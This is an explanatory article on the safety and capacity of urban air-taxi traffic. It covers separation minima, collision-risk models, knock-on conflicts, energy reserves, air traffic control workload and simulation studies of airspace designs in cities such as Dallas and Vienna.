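Low airspace also contains aircraft that do not follow fixed routes, such as police and ambulance helicopters flying to emergencies. US rules keep most small drones below 400 feet, so air taxis would cruise above them but pass through their altitudes on every takeoff and landing. The rules also generally forbid those drones to transmit ADS-B position signals, because so many signals could overload the frequency. Detecting them therefore requires other sensors or another kind of broadcast.

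Hadhazy describes the sky as a big, open space except near take-off and landing zones. An air-taxi network would put many of these zones inside a city.

### People underneath

Where an aircraft comes down affects how many people it hurts. If debris covers an area $A$, the population density is $\rho$ and a fraction $s$ of people are under adequate shelter, the expected number of unprotected people in that area is

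$$N = \rho A(1-s).$$

If an aircraft crashes in a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, scatters debris over 300 square metres, and four in five people are sheltered, an average of 0.6 unsheltered people will be in the debris area. In countryside with 20 people per square kilometre and the same proportion sheltered, the average is about 0.001. The real figures depend on the time of day and on whether roofs can stop a heavy aircraft, but a crash in the city clearly exposes far more people.

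Vinogradov and colleagues report that early studies favored routes over rivers, which expose fewer people to crashes and noise. But power lines over rivers can be a hazard. In March 2025 a helicopter crashed after hitting one about 50 feet above the water, and the NTSB found that the line had no marker balls.

### How much time is left?

Two airliners meeting head-on cover their minimum separation of 5 nautical miles in about 19 seconds. Two air taxis closing at 260 knots cover 500 metres in under 4 seconds. The air taxis are much slower, but the distance between them is smaller by an even larger factor.

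Four seconds is too little time to turn away comfortably. Suppose both aircraft turn in opposite directions with a sideways acceleration $a$, so that they pass a distance $m$ apart. With a closing speed $v$ and a delay $\tau$ before either starts to turn, they must begin at a distance of about

$$D = v\left(\tau + \sqrt{\frac{m}{a}}\right).$$

At 260 knots, $v$ is 134 metres a second. In a turn with 30 degrees of bank, $a$ is about 5.7 metres a second squared. To pass 100 metres apart, the aircraft would need 4.2 seconds and about 560 metres, even if they reacted and banked instantly. If they took three seconds to detect the conflict, choose a response and start to turn, they would need about 960 metres.

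Delays and position errors also take up a larger share of a small gap. Between one ADS-B broadcast and the next, the air taxis would close by 134 metres, more than a quarter of a 500-metre gap. The airliners would close by about 500 metres, or 5% of their 5-nautical-mile gap. A navigation error of 30 metres hardly matters at that distance, but it is 6% of 500 metres. Closer spacing therefore requires more frequent updates, more accurate positions and flight control that holds the path in gusts. Software may react faster than a controller who has to speak over a radio, but the aircraft would still take as long to turn.

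Head-on encounters are the worst case, and one-way lanes would prevent most of them. Regulators have not set final separation standards for automated aircraft, but Vinogradov and colleagues list some provisional ones. One automated aircraft could follow another at 300 feet if it was catching up slowly. At a speed difference of 10 knots, closing that gap would take about 18 seconds, nearly as long as the two airliners have. The aircraft behind would have less time if the one in front braked suddenly. The list also includes a lateral separation of 4,000 feet between automated aircraft and piloted ones flying under visual rules, which gives about nine seconds at a closing speed of 260 knots.

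### After a failure

Height gives a crew time to deal with a failure. In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 ran out of fuel over the Atlantic and glided for about 19 minutes to an airfield in the Azores, and everyone on board survived. Airliners also carry enough fuel to reach another airport and wait there, so most failures do not force an immediate landing.

A winged eVTOL that glides ten metres forward for every metre it descends would cover about 3 kilometres from 1,000 feet. At 100 knots, it would have a minute to reach an open space long enough to land at flying speed. An eVTOL without wings could not glide.

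A helicopter can also land after its engine stops, because air flowing up through the rotor can keep it turning. Just above the ground, the pilot uses the energy in the heavy blades to slow the descent. Many eVTOLs have several small, light rotors that store too little energy for this, and often their blade angles are fixed. If such an aircraft lost all lift while hovering at 100 feet, it would hit the ground in about 2.5 seconds. Helicopters have less of an advantage close to the ground, because at some combinations of low height and low speed they cannot land safely without power either. A parachute for the whole aircraft would not help there, because it needs height to open.

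A total loss of lift should be rare in an aircraft with many motors. Running low on energy is a more ordinary problem, because hovering takes so much power. For an aircraft of weight $W$ with total rotor area $A_r$ in air of density $\rho_a$, the theoretical minimum is

$$P = \frac{W^{3/2}}{\sqrt{2\rho_a A_r}}.$$

An imaginary air taxi might have a mass of 2,000 kilograms, 40 square metres of rotor area and a 150-kilowatt-hour battery. The formula gives about 280 kilowatts for hovering, or 400 after plausible losses. With wings providing the lift, the same aircraft might cruise at 130 knots on about 165 kilowatts. Hovering would then use more than 4% of a full battery per minute, compared with less than 2% for cruising.

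US visual flight rules require a helicopter to carry enough fuel for its trip and another 20 minutes at cruising speed. That reserve would take up 55 kilowatt-hours, over a third of the imaginary air taxi's battery. A reserve for cruising five minutes to a chosen alternative landing site and hovering for one minute to land there would take up only about 20 kilowatt-hours. The smaller reserve makes longer trips possible, but it is adequate only if the alternative site is open when the aircraft arrives. Batteries also deliver less power as they empty, and the vertical landing, which needs the most power, comes at the end of the flight when the charge is lowest.

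Vinogradov and colleagues found several studies in which each route has alternative landing sites and aircraft keep enough charge to reach them, following a European requirement. An aircraft must be able to reach the site from where the failure happens with its remaining thrust, and the site must be free of obstacles and other aircraft. A system on board or on the ground would have to update the choice of site throughout the flight. Closing one landing pad can also affect many aircraft. If the pad receives one every two minutes, five will need another place to land within ten minutes.

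### What is easier at low altitude?

An air taxi's low speed lets it turn much more tightly than an airliner. At 60 knots and 30 degrees of bank, its turn radius is about 170 metres, compared with about 11 kilometres for an airliner at 480 knots. An eVTOL can also slow from 60 knots to a hover in roughly 240 metres with moderate braking. It can then wait briefly for a pad to clear, or land in a space far too small for an aeroplane.

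Thrun's point about spare motors holds for some failures. If one of eight motors stops, the other seven must each produce about 14% more thrust, which designers can allow for. The aircraft can then continue to a landing site, unless the failure has also affected a shared battery or computer.

Short, fixed routes help most. An air taxi could fly between the same two vertiports all day, while an airliner may cross several weather systems and land at any of hundreds of airports. The air taxi's operator could survey every wire near the pads, measure the wind on the rooftops, test the radio link along the whole route and cancel flights when conditions exceed a limit. Cao and colleagues found that the harmful effects of wind were concentrated in a minority of places, which a fixed route could avoid.

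A hired air taxi gets these advantages more easily than a privately owned aircraft, whose owner may want to land at a house or office that nobody has surveyed. But fixed routes also concentrate aircraft in the same narrow strips of sky, which makes conflicts between them more likely.

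## How fast does collision risk grow with traffic?

Extra traffic raises the risk of collision because there are more aircraft and each has more others to hit. If aircraft fly at random, ten times the traffic produces about a hundred times as many conflicts. Routes and rules can greatly reduce the number of conflicts, but it may still grow with the square of the traffic.

### Random traffic

Engineers estimate conflicts in unorganised traffic with a gas model, which treats aircraft like molecules that move independently and sometimes meet. Analysts first used such models to study collision risk between neighbouring routes over the North Atlantic (Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2018, *Three-dimensional conflict count models for unstructured and layered airspace designs*).

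Suppose $N$ aircraft fly level at the same height over an area $A$, and two are in conflict when they come within the separation minimum $S$ of each other. Let $v$ be the average relative speed over all pairs. Relative to one aircraft, another travels an average distance $v$ in an hour, sweeping a strip $v$ long and $2S$ wide, since it can pass within $S$ on either side. The strip covers a fraction $2Sv/A$ of the area, which is the average number of conflicts per hour for one pair.

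Each of the $N$ aircraft can meet $N-1$ others, and halving the product avoids counting every pair twice. If nobody takes avoiding action, the number of conflicts per hour is

$$C = \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\times\frac{2Sv}{A}.$$

Two aircraft flying at speed $V$ have a relative speed of zero if they fly in the same direction and $2V$ if they meet head-on. The average over random headings is $4V/\pi$, or about $1.27V$.

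If 100 aircraft fly at 150 km/h with random headings over a square 30 kilometres on each side, their average relative speed is 191 km/h. With a separation minimum of 500 metres, each pair has about 0.21 conflicts an hour, so the 4,950 pairs have about 1,050 in total. Every conflict involves two aircraft, so each aircraft has about 21 an hour.

| Aircraft | Pairs | Conflicts per hour | Conflicts per aircraft per hour | Average time between an aircraft's conflicts |
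|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 3 | 1 | 57 minutes |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1,050 | 21 | 3 minutes |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 106,000 | 212 | 17 seconds |

Total collision risk grows with the square of the traffic because the number of pairs of aircraft does. The risk to each aircraft grows only in proportion to the traffic, since ten times the traffic gives it ten times as many others to meet. Thrun expected tens of thousands of aircraft overhead, but the most he had ever seen from his window was six. At that density, a pilot would have about an hour between conflicts.

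Most conflicts would not end in a collision even if nobody acted. The same formula gives the collision rate if $S$ is the width of an aircraft instead of the separation minimum. For aircraft 12 metres wide, 2.4% of conflicts would be collisions, or about 25 an hour among the 100 aircraft. The real number would be lower because aircraft assigned the same height do not hold it exactly, so some would pass above or below each other.

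If avoidance fails in a fixed share of conflicts, collisions also grow with the square of traffic, and each passenger's risk per hour grows in proportion to traffic. If traffic grew tenfold, that share would have to fall to a tenth of its original value to keep each passenger as safe as before, and to a hundredth to keep the city's total number of collisions the same.

Sunil and colleagues compared their formulas with simulations of almost three million flights and found close agreement. But most of the simulated traffic fitted the formulas' assumptions, with headings spread evenly in all directions, so the agreement is stronger evidence that the arithmetic is correct than that city traffic would behave this way.

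### How many aircraft would fit?

The separation minimum also limits how many aircraft can fly at one height at once. The tightest arrangement is a honeycomb pattern in which each aircraft is $S$ from its six neighbours and takes up an area of $\frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}S^2$. About a dozen aircraft fit over the 30-kilometre square at the airliner minimum of 5 nautical miles, and about 4,000 fit at a minimum of 500 metres.

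Neither number is a usable capacity. If each aircraft has a circle of diameter $S$ around it, a honeycomb arrangement covers 90.7% of the area, the most that the circles can cover without overlapping. Bulusu and Polishchuk, in *A Threshold Based Airspace Capacity Estimation Method for UAS Traffic Management System*, trace the use of this figure to NASA research on aircraft that all fly in the same direction at the same speed. They object that some people would not get where they wanted to go under those conditions. In a full honeycomb, no aircraft could turn or slow down without breaching the minimum separation.

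The packing limit looks even less realistic when aircraft fly on random headings. With 4,000 aircraft over the square and a minimum separation of 500 metres, each aircraft would have a new conflict about every four seconds. Even with only a dozen aircraft and a minimum separation of 5 nautical miles, each would have one about every 80 seconds.

Halving the minimum separation $S$ lets four times as many aircraft fit in the honeycomb, but in random traffic it allows only twice as many for the same number of conflicts per aircraft. A company that quotes packing figures will therefore overstate what closer spacing can achieve.

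### Setting a separation minimum

A larger separation minimum reduces collisions only by giving people or software more time to act. If nobody acts, doubling $S$ in random traffic doubles the number of conflicts but halves the share that end in a collision, so the number of collisions stays the same.

The minimum separation therefore depends largely on reaction time and manoeuvrability. Suppose two air taxis approach head-on at 150 km/h each, take three seconds to react, and then turn away from each other with 30 degrees of bank. They need about 500 metres to pass 50 metres apart. If each reported position can be wrong by 30 metres, they must aim to pass 110 metres apart and begin 60 metres earlier, which raises the distance to about 680 metres. A 500-metre minimum would be too little for that encounter, but ample for one aircraft slowly overtaking another.

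Drones may fly much closer together. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025) reports that researchers typically propose minimum separations of 50 to 200 metres for drones, and that at these distances a position error can hide a conflict or produce a false one.

Lee, Abramson and colleagues show in *Preliminary Analysis of Separation Standards for Urban Air Mobility* how errors determine the spacing of parallel routes. A NASA design team planned air-taxi routes around Dallas for aircraft expected to stay within about 600 feet of the centreline. The team added a 150-foot buffer, which gave each route 750 feet on either side, and so placed neighbouring centrelines 1,500 feet apart.

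Avoiding wake turbulence, which sinks behind an aircraft, requires more separation. The Dallas designers kept air-taxi corridors 2,500 feet to the side of conventional traffic or 1,000 feet below it so that controllers would not have to warn pilots about wake.

These calculations don't determine how much risk is acceptable. Lee and colleagues explain that experts originally set separation minima largely by experience and judgement. International guidance now recognises two methods. Engineers can show that a new minimum performs as well as one already in use, or estimate its collision risk and compare that with a target.

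Engineers used the second method to define how far drones should stay from other aircraft. They calculated how often a breach of the proposed distance would lead to a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft manoeuvred. A near mid-air collision usually means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. An early study recommended that no more than 5% of breaches should lead to one.

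Later researchers aimed for a risk of 1.5%, so that drones would stay outside most of the zone in which an airliner's collision-avoidance device issues instructions to climb or descend. This required 700 feet of vertical separation, but aircraft under visual flight rules may pass 500 feet above or below others, so the researchers reduced the vertical distance to 450 feet and accepted a risk of 2.2%.

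A safety target also determines how reliable collision avoidance must be. Suppose regulators allowed each aircraft one collision in 10 million flight hours. In the random-traffic example with 100 aircraft, each would have about one collision every two hours if nobody acted, so avoidance could fail only once in about 5 million conflicts. With 1,000 aircraft, it could fail only once in about 50 million. No company could demonstrate that reliability through flight testing alone, because a single aircraft with 21 conflicts an hour would need about 27 years of continuous flight to encounter 5 million.

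Researchers have done little of this work for air taxis. Vinogradov and colleagues searched two databases for papers published up to June 2024 and kept 62 of the 2,039 results. Only about a quarter of those dealt with separation distances between eVTOLs. The reviewers found that researchers often borrowed separation minima from conventional aviation. These may be larger than air taxis need, which could limit traffic unnecessarily.

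But borrowed separation minima are not always too cautious. They assume controllers, pilots and wakes that air taxis may not have, and a smaller distance leaves less time to react, so it is safe only if something else makes up for that lost time. Vinogradov and colleagues also found no comprehensive study of piloted helicopters, partly automated eVTOLs and fully autonomous aircraft sharing one corridor. They suggest basing the distance in such traffic on the least equipped aircraft, or assigning piloted and autonomous aircraft different altitudes.

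### Knock-on conflicts

An aircraft that turns to avoid a second one may fly towards a third, which then has to turn as well. This is rare in light traffic, but in heavy traffic one turn can start a long chain of further turns.

Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Airspace Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Separation*, estimated when these chains get out of control. They assumed that each aircraft keeps itself apart from the others by projecting everyone's current path a fixed time ahead. Let $r$ be the average number of conflicts in each kilometre of path that an aircraft checks, and $L$ the length of its flight. Each time it turns away from a conflict, it abandons a stretch of path it has already checked and has to check a new one. If this adds a distance $k$, the total number of conflicts $c$ on the flight satisfies

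$$c = r(L + kc), \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{rL}{1-rk}.$$

The product $rk$ is the number of new conflicts that each avoidance creates on average. While it is well below 1, the chains soon die out. As it approaches 1, the number of conflicts rises without limit. For random headings, Sunil and colleagues put $r$ at roughly the traffic density multiplied by $S$, which gives a maximum density of

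$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{1}{Sk}.$$

If the aircraft in the earlier example looked 90 seconds ahead, $k$ would be about 3.75 kilometres and the limit would be about 480 aircraft at one height over the square, just over a tenth of the packing limit. Avoidance would increase the number of conflicts by about a quarter with 100 aircraft and double it with 240. The case with 1,000 aircraft would exceed the 480-aircraft limit by a factor of about two.

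Sunil and colleagues tested their formula in 600 simulation runs, with up to 1,000 airliners at one altitude over a 500-nautical-mile square. With a minimum separation of 2.5 nautical miles, the formula closely matched the limit they inferred from the simulations, but with 5 nautical miles it gave less than half the inferred limit. At the larger separation, aircraft spread out as they avoided one another, and the simulation deleted those that left the square, which cut the chains short. A city might not have empty airspace around it for aircraft to spread into. The simulation also gave each aircraft the exact positions of the others.

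A shorter look-ahead time makes knock-on conflicts rarer. When Sunil and colleagues halved it from 5 minutes to 2.5, the extra distance fell from about 47 nautical miles to 24, which roughly doubles the theoretical limit. But the aircraft have less time to turn and fewer chances to detect a conflict. Rahman and colleagues found that, with realistic errors in position and speed, software detects fewer than half of the conflicts in which aircraft would breach separation exactly at the end of the look-ahead time. The software checks again as the aircraft approach, but each missed detection leaves less time to turn.

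Groups of conflicting aircraft can also appear abruptly as traffic grows. Bulusu and Polishchuk simulated small drones over the San Francisco Bay Area and looked for groups of more than three in which each was within 300 metres of another. The probability of such a group rose from almost zero to almost one at around 30,000 flights a day. The simulated drones took no avoiding action, so this threshold is not where a managed system would fail. The abrupt rise does suggest that a system's good record in light traffic is weak evidence of how it would cope with heavy traffic.

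### The energy cost of avoidance

Turning and changing speed use energy, and eVTOLs have little to spare. *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) simulated 10 to 60 aircraft in a circle with a radius of 10 nautical miles. The simulated aircraft resembled the Joby S4, an air taxi with six tilting rotors, and had a 136-kilowatt-hour battery.

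All the aircraft cruised at 2,000 feet, normally at 157 knots. They checked for conflicts 90 seconds ahead, with a target separation of 0.6 nautical miles (about 1.1 kilometres). When two were in conflict, each made the smallest change of speed and direction that would keep them apart. Zongo and Wei ran 200 simulations at each of 11 traffic levels and analysed 71,767 flights across the circle.

Avoiding other aircraft raised the median flight's energy use by less than 1.5% at every traffic level, and 95% of flights used no more than about 4% to 5% extra. None of the simulations produced a near mid-air collision.

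Crowding mainly affected a few flights. The largest increase was 7% with 10 aircraft and 44% with 60, because some aircraft had to avoid several others for a long time. The share of aircraft that began without a conflict fell from 87% to 38%. Reserving 5% for avoidance would be enough for almost every flight, but the exceptions would occur in the heaviest traffic, when landing pads are also most likely to be busy.

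The gas model predicts that sixty aircraft in that circle would each have roughly 45 conflicts an hour, or one every 80 seconds. The formula for knock-on conflicts gives a theoretical limit of about 130 aircraft, so even the busiest simulation stayed below half the limit. Crowding also eased during each run, because all the aircraft started at once and no new aircraft replaced those that left. The low median penalty is therefore good evidence for moderately dense traffic but not for traffic close to the limit.

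Avoiding other aircraft could also take more energy than Zongo and Wei estimated. They divided the energy each aircraft used by the distance it flew, so their percentages include the energy wasted at inefficient speeds but may miss the extra energy used on a longer path. They had no flight-test data to check their model of the aircraft's power. They also simulated only cruising flight, and they expect avoidance to use more energy near vertiports, where an aircraft may have to slow down and hover.

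Safety may limit traffic before energy does. Bulusu, Sengupta and colleagues simulated small drones that avoided one another by descending, in *Capacity Estimation for Low Altitude Airspace*. They allowed at most one lost drone per 1,000 flight hours and at most 10% extra flight distance, and traffic reached the safety limit first. Passenger aircraft would need a far stricter safety limit.

### When aircraft do not fly at random

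Passengers travel between particular places, so real traffic would be denser in some parts of the sky than in others. If flights converge on a vertiport evenly from all directions at a constant speed, traffic density doubles each time the distance to the vertiport halves. It rises further when the aircraft slow down to land. The gas model assumes aircraft are spread evenly, so it does not account for this crowding. Many simulations don't account for it either. Zongo and Wei left out take-offs and landings, and Lee and colleagues ignored conflicts in the airspace immediately around each vertiport.

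Routes remove some conflicts and gather others at crossings. Kendall and Clarke (2026), in *An Analytical Methodology for Quantifying Airspace Conflict Rate and Complexity*, calculated how far apart in time two aircraft must reach a crossing. For equal speeds $V$ and an angle $\theta$ between their headings, their formula becomes

$$t = \frac{2S}{V}\sin\frac{\theta}{2}.$$

Two aircraft flying at 150 km/h on perpendicular routes must reach the crossing at least 17 seconds apart to stay 500 metres from each other. If one aircraft a minute flies along each route and nobody coordinates the two streams, about 34 pairs an hour will be in conflict. If each route is 30 kilometres long, the two routes hold 24 aircraft. The same number flying at random over a square with 30-kilometre sides would have about 59 conflicts an hour. The routes reduce conflicts by over 40%, but all the remaining conflicts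 happen around the crossing.

The number of conflicts at the crossing still grows with the square of the traffic, so doubling the flow on both routes raises it from 34 to about 136 an hour. *Analytical Models of Perceived Air Traffic Control Conflicts*, an earlier paper on airliner routes, finds the same square relationship for both crossing and overtaking aircraft.

Good timing can remove these conflicts if traffic is light enough. With one aircraft a minute on each route, a planner could time each aircraft to cross midway between two on the other route, 30 seconds from either. With two a minute, the gap would be at most 15 seconds, less than the 17 required. The planner would then have to send some aircraft across at a different height or reduce the flow.

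Adding routes can reduce or increase conflicts, depending on how heavy the traffic is. Kendall and Clarke calculated conflict rates for airliners flying at 458 knots through a hexagonal area with sides of 15 nautical miles and a 5-mile minimum separation. They compared three entry and exit points with seven. Using three produced fewer conflicts in light traffic because fewer paths crossed, but more in heavy traffic because aircraft on the same route came too close to one another. The best arrangement for direct routes in heavy traffic kept most aircraft at the three main entry points and moved a few to the others.

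Kendall and Clarke also found that direct paths produced fewer conflicts than paths through a central point, which crowded the middle and made aircraft meet at wider angles. Their rates are upper bounds, and they assumed that traffic from different entry points was uncoordinated, so planned timing could reduce conflicts.

One-way flows and separate heights for different directions can remove far more conflicts. In the gas model, dividing cruising aircraft evenly among eight layers, each for a 45-degree range of headings, means each aircraft can meet only an eighth as many others. It also cuts their average relative speed to about a fifth. Together these changes reduce conflicts between cruising aircraft by a factor of about 40. The layers do not protect aircraft that climb or descend through them. In 2018 simulations by Sunil and colleagues, these aircraft caused most of the remaining conflicts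 when each layer had a narrow range of headings. Short air-taxi trips would involve a lot of climbing and descending for the distance flown.

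## Who would direct the traffic, and how much could a city hold?

Over much of a large US city today, an air traffic controller would have to assign the layers, routes and crossing times that keep conflicts rare. Vascik, Balakrishnan and Hansman (2018), in *Assessment of Air Traffic Control for Urban Air Mobility and Unmanned Systems*, found that controlled airspace reached the ground over 43% of Los Angeles, 56% of Dallas and 65% of Boston. Controlled airspace would be entered on 94% of the 32 trips they considered that air taxis might make in those cities.

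### Why more controllers would not be enough

Vascik and colleagues concluded that under instrument flight rules, the minimum separation required between aircraft mostly determines how many a controller's block of airspace can hold. Under visual flight rules, aircraft can fly closer together, and the workload of controllers and pilots sets the limit. Near São Paulo's main airport, only six helicopters may fly at a time, and a single controller often authorises them.

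Uber, which then planned an air-taxi service, proposed up to 27,000 flights a day over a single city, when US controllers were handling about 44,000 a day nationwide. If each flight needed 40 seconds of radio conversation, a frequency in constant use could serve 90 flights an hour. Handling 27,000 flights over 16 hours would then take 19 frequencies, each with its own controller and sector.

Dividing the sky into smaller sectors also creates work, because controllers must hand over each flight at every boundary. At 130 knots, an air taxi would cross a five-mile sector in just over two minutes.

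An airshow in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, shows how much extra staff can help. In July 2017 the airport brought in as many as 64 controllers and used special procedures, and traffic rose from about 400 take-offs and landings a day to more than 3,000. However, Vascik and colleagues note that major airshows have had a higher accident rate than commercial flying, and that air-taxi companies might not be able to afford so many controllers.

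New York took the opposite approach above the Hudson River, where the FAA cut a strip out of the surrounding controlled airspace. Pilots there follow special rules and avoid one another by eye. Helicopters made over 60,000 take-offs, landings and transits in the strip in 2015 without help from controllers. In 2009, however, a light aircraft and a sightseeing helicopter collided over the river, killing nine people. Because the arrangement relies on pilots seeing one another, it would not transfer directly to pilotless aircraft.

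### Agreeing on flights before take-off

NASA and the FAA have designed a system in which private companies would coordinate most air-taxi traffic. *Urban Air Mobility Airspace Dynamic Density*, by Spirkovska, Kulkarni and colleagues, describes the version NASA simulated around Dallas. Before take-off, each operator files an "operational intent", which gives the expected time, speed and height at every waypoint. In a process called strategic deconfliction, a network of service providers exchanges these plans, looks for flights that would come too close, and can then delay a flight or change its path.

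The order in which the planner schedules flights affects how long people wait. Hemmati and colleagues, whose method holds aircraft on the ground until their paths are clear, tested every possible order in their small simulation. Seven flights have 5,040 possible orders, but 20 flights have more than two quintillion, so a city's planner could not try them all. It would need a simple rule, such as scheduling flights in the order they are filed, and that rule would determine which company's passengers wait.

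Plans must also allow for aircraft that run early or late. In the earlier example of two perpendicular routes, aircraft at 150 km/h had to reach the crossing at least 17 seconds apart. If flights alternate between the routes, about 210 an hour could cross. If each aircraft may be up to 20 seconds early or late, the planned gap has to be 57 seconds, and only about 63 an hour could cross. Adjusting speeds along the way could recover some of that capacity, so most designs combine planning with in-flight corrections.

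### Corridors, layers and self-separation

Corridors keep air taxis apart from other traffic. In NASA's simulation, each corridor has two tracks, one for each direction. Only aircraft that meet performance requirements may enter, and controllers do not separate the traffic inside. Outside the corridors, air taxis follow the ordinary rules.

Busier corridors would need more lanes and a way for aircraft to enter them. *Integrated Take-off Management and Trajectory Optimization for Merging Control* (2025) proposes a bundle of lanes arranged roughly in a semicircle. Short flights use the outer lanes, many of which connect directly to a vertiport. Longer flights first join an outer lane and then move to an inner one through a passing zone. This keeps aircraft that have just taken off from disturbing the fastest through traffic.

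Sorting aircraft into altitude layers by heading still lets them fly direct routes. Other designs have aircraft keep themselves apart, so the system needs no central planner. Vascik and colleagues note that self-separation works less well when some aircraft do not take part.

### Automated flight rules

SkyGrid's *Automated Flight Rules*, written with Wisk and supported by Boeing, describes how separate rules for automated aircraft would work. Properly equipped aircraft could use ordinary airspace and would behave there much like today's instrument or visual flights. For heavy traffic, the three companies, which all have a commercial stake in the idea, want a new category of airspace called Class X.

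In Class X, a computer system on the ground would keep the aircraft apart and send them instructions digitally. Controllers would decide which routes were open and how much traffic each could take, but would not direct individual aircraft. Private pilots and ambulance helicopters could still cross the airspace by following set procedures.

NASA's design divides the work of directing traffic among several service providers. SkyGrid accepts that arrangement for planning before take-off but prefers a single system for changes in flight, when there is little time for several computers to coordinate. It also wants ground radar to check the positions that aircraft report, because those reports can be false or missing.

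The companies have proposed procedures but have not shown that they work at scale. Regulators would still need standards for the ground system, its data links and the spacing between routes. SkyGrid gives no estimate of how many aircraft Class X could hold. Its roadmap begins with software that schedules flights under existing rules and ends with the full system running with little or no human supervision.

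### One flight from request to landing

In a hypothetical trip under the Class X procedures, a passenger books a 20-nautical-mile flight from a suburb to the city centre for about 5 p.m. The operator sends the traffic system a route with a time for each waypoint. The system checks that the pads, the route and its crossings have room, then reserves a take-off at 5:04 and a landing at 5:15.

The aircraft is ready at 5:03, but the system holds it on the ground until 5:05 because another flight joining the same approach is running a minute late. SkyGrid proposes such holds as the main way to space flights of less than 30 nautical miles. Waiting on the ground uses little energy, and changing speed makes little difference on a short trip. Slowing from 130 to 120 knots over 10 nautical miles delays an arrival by only 23 seconds.

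During the flight, the system compares the aircraft's position with its plan. Some routes might allow an error of 0.1 nautical miles, or about 185 metres, to either side. If the aircraft strays further, the system sends it instructions for returning, warns any other aircraft in danger and moves them if necessary.

An aircraft breaks down on the destination pad four minutes before the air taxi is due to land there. The system looks for a free pad that the air taxi can reach with its remaining charge, checks the new path against all other flights, and sends the change. The air taxi confirms that it can fly the new route and acknowledges the instruction.

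If the data link fails before the acknowledgement arrives, the system cannot determine whether the aircraft received the change. SkyGrid leaves contingency procedures for future papers. The system would have to keep both paths clear until radar showed which one the aircraft was following, and the aircraft would need a rule it could follow on its own.

An aircraft that loses contact could be required to continue on the last route it acknowledged. In this case that route ends at a blocked pad, so the aircraft would also need a backup pad agreed before take-off. Several flights could share one backup if failures were rare and independent, but a network outage could cut off dozens of aircraft at once. Planning for such an outage would mean leaving more pads empty or allowing fewer aircraft into the air.

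### Four designs for an imaginary city

How much traffic these designs could handle depends on congestion as well as on how many aircraft fit. According to *Real-time Traffic Simulation and Management for Large-scale Urban Air Mobility* (2024), flow in simulated city airspace follows a curve like the one for roads. Adding aircraft at first increases the number of completed trips, but the gains shrink, and beyond a critical density the airspace becomes congested.

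The Metropolis project, led by Delft University of Technology, tested far more traffic than any real city has. Sunil, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of Traffic Structure on Airspace Capacity*, simulated an imaginary city of about 5,500 square kilometres, with between 2,625 and 4,875 personal aircraft in the air at once. The aircraft had to stay 250 metres apart horizontally or 150 feet vertically. The researchers compared four designs:

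- **Full Mix:** aircraft fly direct routes at whatever height suits them.
- **Layers:** aircraft fly direct routes, but each 300-foot layer accepts only a 45-degree range of headings.
- **Zones:** aircraft follow one-way ring roads and radial roads in the sky.
- **Tubes:** aircraft follow a fixed network, and a planner reserves a time for each one at every junction.

Layers gave the best balance of safety, energy use and stability. At the heavier traffic levels, avoiding one conflict in Full Mix or Zones tended to create others, so avoidance increased the total number of conflicts. In Layers, avoidance reduced the total even in the heaviest traffic. Zones and Tubes made flights longer and concentrated aircraft at junctions, which led to more conflicts and losses of separation.

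The test put Tubes at a disadvantage because its planner ignored the wind, so aircraft reached junctions at the wrong times. They also could not manoeuvre to avoid one another except when a rogue aircraft appeared. The result is good evidence against relying on a plan that isn't corrected in flight, but weaker evidence against fixed routes in general. Sunil and colleagues also spread trips fairly evenly over 1,600 landing sites, which favours direct flight. They meant to rank the four designs rather than measure capacity, and all four had many losses of separation.

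### Planning and self-separation in Vienna

In *Metropolis II*, a later project, Veytia, Badea and colleagues tested how to divide the work between a central planner and the aircraft. They simulated small delivery drones over Vienna with a minimum horizontal separation of 32 metres. In one version, a planner removed conflicts before take-off and the drones made no corrections. In another, the drones separated themselves. A hybrid version used both methods.

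Planning alone and self-separation alone led to similar numbers of losses of separation. The self-separating drones had about ten times as many conflicts in heavy traffic but resolved most of them in flight. Combining the two methods led to the fewest losses of separation but the longest delays.

But the hybrid also sent many drones around the city on a ring road, which halved the peak density over the centre. Some of its safety therefore came from the routes, as Veytia and colleagues acknowledge. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre that led the work on the hybrid, recommends a hybrid for European cities in *A unified approach to airspace design and separation management for U-space*. U-space is the European system of traffic services for drones.

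### Gridlock between buildings

Aircraft that fly between buildings cannot turn aside, so they have to slow down or stop. Aarts, Ellerbroek and Knoop simulated this at Delft in *Capacity of a constrained urban airspace* (2023), using a grid of one-way airways that covered about 8 square kilometres. All the aircraft flew at the same height, cruised at 10 metres a second and could hover.

With a minimum separation of 50 metres, the grid could hold up to about 259 aircraft before gridlock. Queues at a busy crossing could extend back to the previous one, and in some runs every aircraft eventually stopped. Overloading a single crossing could cause this. Doubling the separation to 100 metres cut the maximum to 93 aircraft.

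Flying faster did not let more aircraft fit, but it let more complete their trips. If $q$ aircraft enter each second and each stays for an average of $T$ seconds, the average number in the air is

$$N = qT.$$

At the limit, 0.78 aircraft entered the grid each second and each stayed about five and a half minutes. When Aarts and colleagues halved the cruising speed, the grid held about as many aircraft, but each stayed almost twice as long, so only half as many could enter each second. Hovering in a long queue would drain an air taxi's battery, so passenger traffic would reach its limit well before gridlock.

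### Dallas, Los Angeles and the Bay Area

NASA researchers Cummings, Denham and Smith measured capacity by delay in *Effect of Airspace Characteristics on Urban Air Mobility Airspace Capacity*. They simulated a day with 5,696 requested trips around Dallas and another with 6,147 around Los Angeles, cancelling any flight that would be more than 15 minutes late. Even with pilotless aircraft and the costs expected in 15 to 20 years, their model did not produce enough passengers for hundreds of simultaneous flights, so they had to assume fares below their lowest estimate.

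In the Dallas simulation, over a third of the traffic used one vertiport at the main airport. The vertiport lay in a narrow corridor that only one aircraft could use at a time. With a realistic fleet, the average delay was 11 minutes and the simulation cancelled 3,111 flights. Making the southern part of the corridor two-way reduced cancellations to 2,128, and replacing the vertiport with one at each end of the corridor reduced them to 1,789.

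An impossibly large fleet had a bigger effect, reducing cancellations to 400 on the same routes, because operators no longer had to fly empty aircraft to waiting passengers. A company that estimates capacity from passenger trips alone will therefore leave out empty flights, a major source of traffic.

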